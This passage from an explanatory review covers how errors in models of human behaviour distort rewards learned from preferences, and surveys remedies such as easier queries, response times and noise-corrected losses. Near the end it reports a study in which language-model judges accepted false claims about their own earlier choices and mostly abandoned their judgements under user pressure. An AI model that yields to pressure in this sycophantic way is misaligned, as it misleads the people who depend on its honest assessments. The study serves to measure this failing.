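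In the earlier example where 20% of answers are flipped at random, the learner estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.57, an error of 0.43. The divergence is about 0.02. If gaps can't exceed 1, then c is about 0.2 and the bound allows an error of 0.46, close to the actual 0.43. If gaps can be as large as 10, c is only 0.000045 and the bound allows an error of 30, which is too large to be useful. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the allowed error.

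Even natural behaviour can violate the condition. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Their experiments are more encouraging, because a small divergence led to a small reward error in every simulation. Some simulated people crossed grids while underestimating how often they would be pushed off course, or while caring too much about nearby rewards. Others flew a lander in a video game with a wrong idea of its physics, or after too little practice. The researchers then trained a program to imitate 10 real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the response model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this program, the reward error fell.

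These tests were fairly easy because the learner had to infer only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. In the test with real players, the response model also moved directly towards the right answer. Researchers who add one bias to a model but leave out another may not get any closer to the right answer.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a response model do not change what a learner concludes from unlimited data. They consider three common models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected total reward, as in the definition of regret. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises her reward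 plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably.

The answer depends on whether the learned reward only has to lead to the same best policies as the true one or has to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
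| Boltzmann | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

These errors can vary with the person's objective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that α may depend on the reward function in any way.

The results in the table concern demonstrations, but Skalse and Abate derive them from a principle that also covers comparisons. A wrong response model is harmless if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts someone with a different reward function would, and that function serves the intended purpose as well as the true one.

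Suppose an annotator values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 4, but answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for the square roots of these values, 0, 1 and 2. The learner gets the order right, so a system using the learned values can still pick the best outcome, but it can choose wrongly when outcomes are uncertain. For example, it will choose the middle outcome over a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst, although the gamble is worth 1.6 on average to the annotator and the middle outcome only 1. A wrong β multiplies all the values by the same positive number, so it changes neither kind of choice. A bonus for length can distort both if it changes which reply comes first.

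The principle depends on Skalse and Abate's assumption that some reward function fits the data exactly under the learner's model. Comparisons often violate this assumption, because random flips or changing moods can make an exact fit impossible. The learner may then rank the options wrongly, as with the warm and plain replies. So the favorable result for Boltzmann demonstrators doesn't carry over to a learner that pools comparisons across many pairs.

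### Small errors about time and consequences

None of the three models allows for a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in the discount factor, however small, can make the learned reward substantially wrong. In 2022, they had presumed that an almost correct discount factor would lead to an almost correct reward.

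Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and learns a reward that gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These amounts cancel out, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so they don't affect the behaviour the learner predicts, and it can't rule them out from the demonstrations. But if the right discount factor is 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980 points. A system that uses the learned reward with this discount factor gains 10 points from each needless visit. Multiplying both amounts by 100 would raise the gain to 1,000.

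A learner that penalises large rewards would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards could prevent some of these failures, as long as the set still includes the true reward. The problem doesn't arise when annotators compare chatbot replies and each reply has a single reward, because the model of how annotators choose then has no discount factor. It can arise when annotators compare clips by regret, which depends on a discount factor.

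Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can lead to an almost completely wrong ranking of policies, for any response model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. The same can happen with comparisons. An annotator with β = 1 picks short replies 50.25% of the time if they are better by 0.01 points, and 49.75% of the time if they are worse by 0.01. A response model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the learner's conclusion.

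The measure of error ignores the scale of rewards, so it counts this reversal as heavily as one between good advice and dangerous advice. If the annotator answers carefully, a near-even split means they barely prefer one option to the other, and the reversal does almost no harm. But a careless annotator with a strong preference could produce the same split.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic than Skalse and Abate partly because they measure the distance between reward parameters and assume that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that many rewards usually fit equally well, and that rewards can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Both sets of results are correct under their own assumptions. For comparisons between options that each have their own reward, Hong and colleagues' assumption is reasonable once the zero point is fixed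 and enough pairs connect the options, and their bound is then informative if the gaps are moderate. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for rewards learned from clips or demonstrations, where large rewards can cancel out unnoticed.

### Mistakes about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

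They simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave a robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have shown. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. A negative number means the robot earned more with the wrong list.

| Routes on the robot's list | Could the person show the best route? | Average loss |
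|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's routes and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's routes and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's routes and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's routes and others | No | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel out because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns one case into the other, and the person demonstrates the same route in both. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero whenever this symmetry holds.

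In the last case, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose she can only choose between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options omits the other bad route but includes several shorter, safer ones that she cannot take. She seems to have picked the worst route on the list, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long journeys. Losses varied widely around the average, with a maximum of 24.7 and a median of zero in every case. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, because a list that includes all the person's options rules out this worst case.

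Preference queries largely avoid the problem, because the learner's data include both options shown to the annotator. But the annotator may not have considered both. If she reads only the reply with clear headings and picks it, she is in the same position as the shopper, and the learner will overestimate how much she values headings.

### People who are still learning what they like

Errors can also shrink as a person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres she enjoys. The system observes which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

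The first assumption is only that a viewer's average loss per film, compared with always choosing her best genre, shrinks towards zero. A recommender system can then do well by recommending the genre she chose last, since its total loss will be hardly larger than hers. But it can't learn how much she likes the other genres. If she tries five comedies and then watches only thrillers, she may like comedies slightly less or much less.

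They then assume that she chooses each genre with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is her current estimate of its reward, and that her estimates approach the true rewards. The system can then recover the rewards from how often she chooses each genre, if it knows β and the sum of the rewards. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 point more than comedies, β = 1, and she is equally likely to pick either for the first 100 films. The system estimates the gap at 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks toward zero as she makes more choices, but leave some stronger guarantees as conjectures.

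These results concern someone who chooses repeatedly from the same options and experiences the outcomes, whereas most annotators see each pair of replies once and never find out whether they chose well. The guarantees also require the person's errors to fade, so they don't cover a steady bias towards long replies.

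## What reduces the errors or their effect?

Many combinations of objectives and errors fit the same answers, so a remedy needs a better way of asking, an extra measurement or an assumption about how people err. Which of these helps depends on the source of the error.

| Source of error | What can help | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Easier queries, a tie option | Knowing which pairs people find hard |
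| No settled preference | Repeating questions, a tie option | People not just remembering their first answer |
| Misread questions | Rewording, training, explaining the query | People understanding the instructions as intended |
| Missing facts | Asking once people know the outcome | Outcomes that don't mostly reflect luck |
| Misleading cues | Measuring the bias on pairs of equal quality | The bias being the same on other pairs |
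| Steering | Strategyproof methods | Some structure in people's preferences |
| Wrong key presses | A corrected loss | Knowing the error rate |
| Uneven care | A separate β for each annotator | Annotators sharing an objective |

### Choosing questions that people can answer

A learner can often choose which pair to ask about next. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that choosing the pair whose answer is hardest to predict can lead to questions the person can't answer reliably. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the possible speeds if she could answer accurately, but she can't tell the two apart.

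They instead choose the query with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over possible rewards of H(answer, given that reward).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. A coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known, so it measures how hard the question is for the person.

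For example, suppose the owner's ideal speed is equally likely to be 2 or 8 metres per second, and she loses 1 point for each metre per second away from it. The learner predicts a 50% chance of either answer, both when she compares 4.9 with 5.1 and when she compares 2 with 8. But with β = 1, she picks the better speed only 55% of the time in the first comparison and 99.8% of the time in the second. Her answer therefore provides 0.007 bits of information in the first comparison and 0.975 bits in the second.

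Bıyık and colleagues compared choosing questions by information gain with volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. They proved that volume removal gives two identical options the highest possible score. They then had 15 people answer questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answer questions about a real robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method per task, in random order. Participants found the information gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a response model, because participants judged the result themselves. But the studies were small, and participants began by ranking the features of the task, which may have made their answers unusually consistent.

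The same approach can limit fatigue. If the learner subtracts a penalty from each query's information gain, it can stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty.

People can still make systematic errors on queries that seem easy to the learner. For example, an annotator who overrates long replies may quickly and confidently give the wrong answer when one reply is much longer. Choosing queries also changes which pairs are in the dataset, and this can change the learned ranking when no single reward fits all the answers.

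### Offering a tie

Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users say that two options were about equal. Their response model includes a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1)·P(A)·P(B).

With δ = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With δ = 1, an annotator who values A one point above B picks A 50% of the time, B 12%, and "about equal" 38%. Without the "about equal" option, she would pick B 27% of the time. The option consistently reduced wrong answers in the simulations, but the simulated users followed this formula exactly. The studies with real people didn't include the option.

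A tired annotator might use the tie button to avoid comparing the replies, but this does less damage than a shortcut such as picking the longer reply. The earlier annotator prefers the short necklace reply by one point but is too tired to compare replies on 40% of queries. If she picks the longer reply on those queries, the learner ranks the two replies in the wrong order. If she declares a tie and the learner counts it as half an answer for each reply, the learned gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but the order is right.

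An annotator may choose "about equal" because both replies are equally good, because she doesn't know enough mathematics to judge them, or because she is torn between thoroughness and brevity. Only the first reason justifies giving both replies the same reward. Separate buttons would help distinguish these reasons. Christiano and colleagues, for example, let annotators say that two clips were impossible to compare.

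### Explaining what a query is for

People may also overlook the feature the learner needs to know about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested whether naming that feature helps. Twelve people compared clips of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The researchers told them to favour clips in which the arm kept the mug upright, stayed close to the table and kept away from a laptop and a person.

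The learner started from simulated demonstrations that ignored one of these objectives, either the distance to the laptop or the distance to the person. The researchers tested two changes. The first was a message telling participants that the robot was uncertain about the neglected distance and asking them to focus on it. In the second, the learner discarded what it had inferred about that distance from the demonstrations, so that more of its queries would be about that distance. Each participant answered 20 queries with neither change, 20 with each change alone, and 20 with both.

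Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). The message also made queries easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But when participants ranked all four conditions, they didn't significantly prefer the ones with a message. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the other features.

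The message always named the right feature, so the study tested explanations under favourable conditions. The researchers also assigned the objectives, so the study can't show whether such a message would distort people's own priorities.

The explanation also changes how the learner interprets the answers. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature and set it to zero for every feature the message doesn't name. If the message names the distance from the laptop but not the coffee's tilt, and someone rejects a clip because the coffee tilts, the learner will wrongly attribute the choice to the distance. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the message peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

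### Recording response times

With β = 1, people almost never make mistakes when the reward gap is 10 or 20, so their choices can't distinguish the two gaps. Response times might, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers evidence as she thinks. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations along the way, and she answers when it reaches a barrier at +a or −a. A larger gap makes the evidence reach the right barrier sooner and more reliably. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so she takes longer but makes fewer mistakes. The model implies that

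P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a/gap) × tanh(a × gap).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice is tanh(a × gap). Dividing it by the average time gives

average choice / average decision time = gap/a.

The table shows the model's predictions for a = 0.5, or β = 1.

| Reward gap | Wrong choices | Decision time, compared with equal options |
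|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 10% |

Response times can also help separate carefulness from strength of preference, which choices alone can't do. A person with a gap of 1 and a = 0.5 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does a person with a gap of 0.5 and a = 1, but the second person takes four times as long on average. This assumes that the random fluctuations are equally strong in both people.

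Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to individual participants in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated how those people would answer new queries. Learners that used response times misidentified the best option less often than those that used only choices. For close pairs, response times added little but did no harm. The simulated people followed the model that the learners assumed, so these tests don't show how well the method would work if people departed from that model.

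*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to data that the learner didn't choose. The method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and average response times, then uses a loss in which small errors in these estimates largely cancel out. The largest test uses a real image dataset but simulated choices and response times.

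Chatbot replies pose a further problem because people need time to read them. The two necklace replies total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. Differences in reading time could easily hide differences in decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest, instead of relying on exact times, and trains the learner to give larger reward gaps to faster answers. Ranking each person's answers separately prevents a naturally quick reader from seeming to have stronger preferences. In simulated data, this method matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The tests on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

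Response times are easy to collect, since even experiments that weren't designed to study timing often record timestamps, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out. But a fast answer doesn't always reflect a strong preference. Someone may answer quickly because they only glanced at two replies and picked the longer one, and a learner that treats fast answers as signs of strong preferences would make this error worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times.

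### Correcting for random flips

In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a loss that corrects for wrong key presses at a known rate. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary loss for an answer, and suppose that each answer has the same chance ε of being reversed. The corrected loss is

((1 − ε)·L(chosen, rejected) − ε·L(rejected, chosen))/(1 − 2ε).

It equals the ordinary loss on average. Suppose the annotator meant to choose A over B:

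1. With probability 1 − ε, the dataset records A as chosen, and the top of the fraction is (1 − ε)·L(A, B) − ε·L(B, A).
2. With probability ε, it records B as chosen, and the top is (1 − ε)·L(B, A) − ε·L(A, B).
3. In the average, the L(B, A) terms cancel out, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)·L(A, B).
4. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(A, B).

The correction restores the gaps that random flips shrink, but it needs more data and an accurate value of ε. With ε = 0.2 and a true gap of 1, the learner needs about 3.3 times as many answers to reach the same precision as it would without flips. If ε is still 0.2 but the true gap is 4, a learner that assumes ε = 0.1 will estimate the gap as 1.8. If the learner assumes ε = 0.3, the better option will win more often than its model allows, and its estimate will grow without limit.

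### When mistakes depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own chance of a flip, ε(x). If p is the predicted chance of the recorded answer before any flip, their loss is

−log((1 − ε(x))·p + ε(x)·(1 − p)).

Setting ε(x) = 0.05 for every pair matches Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random. Xu and colleagues instead estimate ε(x) from the replies' lengths, their learned rewards, and how predictable their text is to the language model. When ε(x) is above one half, training treats the recorded answer as more likely wrong than right.

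They tested the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. They used a formula based on features of the replies to choose which pairs' labels to reverse. The table shows how often a small language model, after training, picked the right reply on unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

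| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The correction with a single ε fails at high error rates because it can't restore the right winner when most labels of a certain kind are wrong. Xu and colleagues' method can, but the test favored it because the formula that selected the labels had the same form as the one the learner fitted. On unaltered labels, the method raised accuracy, but the chatbot's replies were no better than with ordinary DPO. They beat the original model's replies 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO. UltraFeedback also contains AI feedback, so these results are weak evidence about human mistakes.

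Estimating ε(x) is difficult because different combinations of preferences and mistakes can explain the same labels. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right preferences or the right flip rates when given the other. In practice it has to estimate both, so they first train the flip model for a while, then alternate between learning the preferences and the flip rates. When they skipped the initial flip-model training on another dataset with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

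The method also can't represent a consistent bias toward longer replies. Its features are the same whichever reply the annotator picked, so they can describe how often she errs on a pair but not which reply her errors favour. Suppose a long reply is better than a short one by 1 point, but the annotator overrates it by 2 points. She would pick it 95% of the time instead of 73%. Flipping answers can only give a rate between 27% and 73%, so no value of ε(x) can produce 95%.

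### A separate β for each annotator

Some annotators are more careful than others. Suppose three people prefer the short reply by 1 point. One has β = 3 and picks it 95% of the time, while the other two have β = 0.2 and pick it 55% of the time. A learner that uses the majority answer gets the order right 77% of the time. One that is given each person's β uses the careful annotator's answer instead and gets the order right 95% of the time.

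A learner can make more errors if it assumes a β that is too high or too low. Suppose earlier evidence gives an 80% probability that the short reply is better, and the learner then gets one new answer. If the answer comes from a careless annotator with β = 0.2 but the learner assumes β = 3, it follows her answer and is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 20% if it had ignored her. If she has β = 3 but the learner assumes 0.2, it ignores her answer and is wrong 20% of the time instead of 5%. Overestimating β adds more errors in this example, but underestimating it would add more if the earlier evidence had given a probability of only 60%.

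More answers can correct either an underestimate or an overestimate of β, but only if the learner keeps asking. A learner that underestimates β asks more questions than it needs, while one that overestimates β may become confident too soon and stop. Overestimating is therefore riskier when the learner decides how many questions to ask.

Estimating each person's β requires annotators who share an objective and answer at least some of the same questions. Otherwise the estimate can't separate carelessness from a weaker preference between the options. Shared biases also distort the results. If most annotators favour long replies, the learned reward will be higher for long replies, and the person who picks the longer reply most reliably will seem the most careful.

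### Replacing the annotator with a language model

Language models don't get tired, but they have their own biases, including a preference for long replies. Wu tested whether they stick to their judgements. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of replies and explained their choices. In one condition, Wu then falsely told the model, in a calm tone, that it had chosen the other reply. In another, Wu told the model that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider.

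Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. Pressure had a much larger effect. The 13 models that received the intended prompt gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

Wu also ran the test with models asked to choose without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% when its reasons were in the conversation. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six almost always rejected the claim either way. So some models seem to rely on their earlier explanation to reject the claim, while others can reject it without one.

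These tests measure how easily a model changes a judgement, not whether its first judgement was right. A labelling system can record the first answer before anyone comments on it. The results matter more if the prompt reveals which reply someone favours, because the model may just agree with that person. But a model whose job is to predict what a particular user wants should change its answer when she says she prefers the other reply.

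The models include GPT-4o-mini and other older systems, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Even a model that never gives in can't report a person's taste without information about that person. Model judges are therefore most useful when someone can check their answers, as in mathematics, or when the judges can learn from a person's earlier choices.

### Should researchers remove inconsistent annotators?

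Removing unreliable answers seems like an obvious remedy, but consistency is a poor test of accuracy. Suppose an annotator answers each question twice and the researchers keep only the answers that match. If she picks A with probability p, then A's share of the remaining answers is

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

One filter asks each question twice and keeps only the answers that agree. If the two answers are independent, this squares the odds of each choice and so doubles every learned gap between options. When a person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the effect is the same as doubling β, and the order of the options doesn't change. But if she picks the longer of two replies about a necklace 73% of the time because she overrates length, the filter raises that share to 88%, which makes her answers look more reliable while strengthening the mistake.

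Removing whole annotators can also discard real values. Someone with a mild preference of 1 point gives the same answer twice 61% of the time, while an equally careful person with a strong preference of 3 points does so 91% of the time. Requiring 80% consistency would remove the first person for caring less. It could also remove people who are torn between values, or whose standards depend on the details of a request. Excluding people who fail a quiz about the rules, as Knox and colleagues did, is easier to justify because quiz results don't depend on which options people prefer.

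Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing inconsistent annotators leads to a better chatbot. RIME's mixed results with noisy labels don't show whether it would, because they concern simulated annotators and individual labels.

Researchers could directly test whether removing inconsistent annotators helps by training one chatbot on everyone's answers, another without the inconsistent annotators' answers, and a third without the answers of the same number of annotators chosen at random. They could then ask all the original annotators, including those removed, to use the three chatbots and say which served them best.
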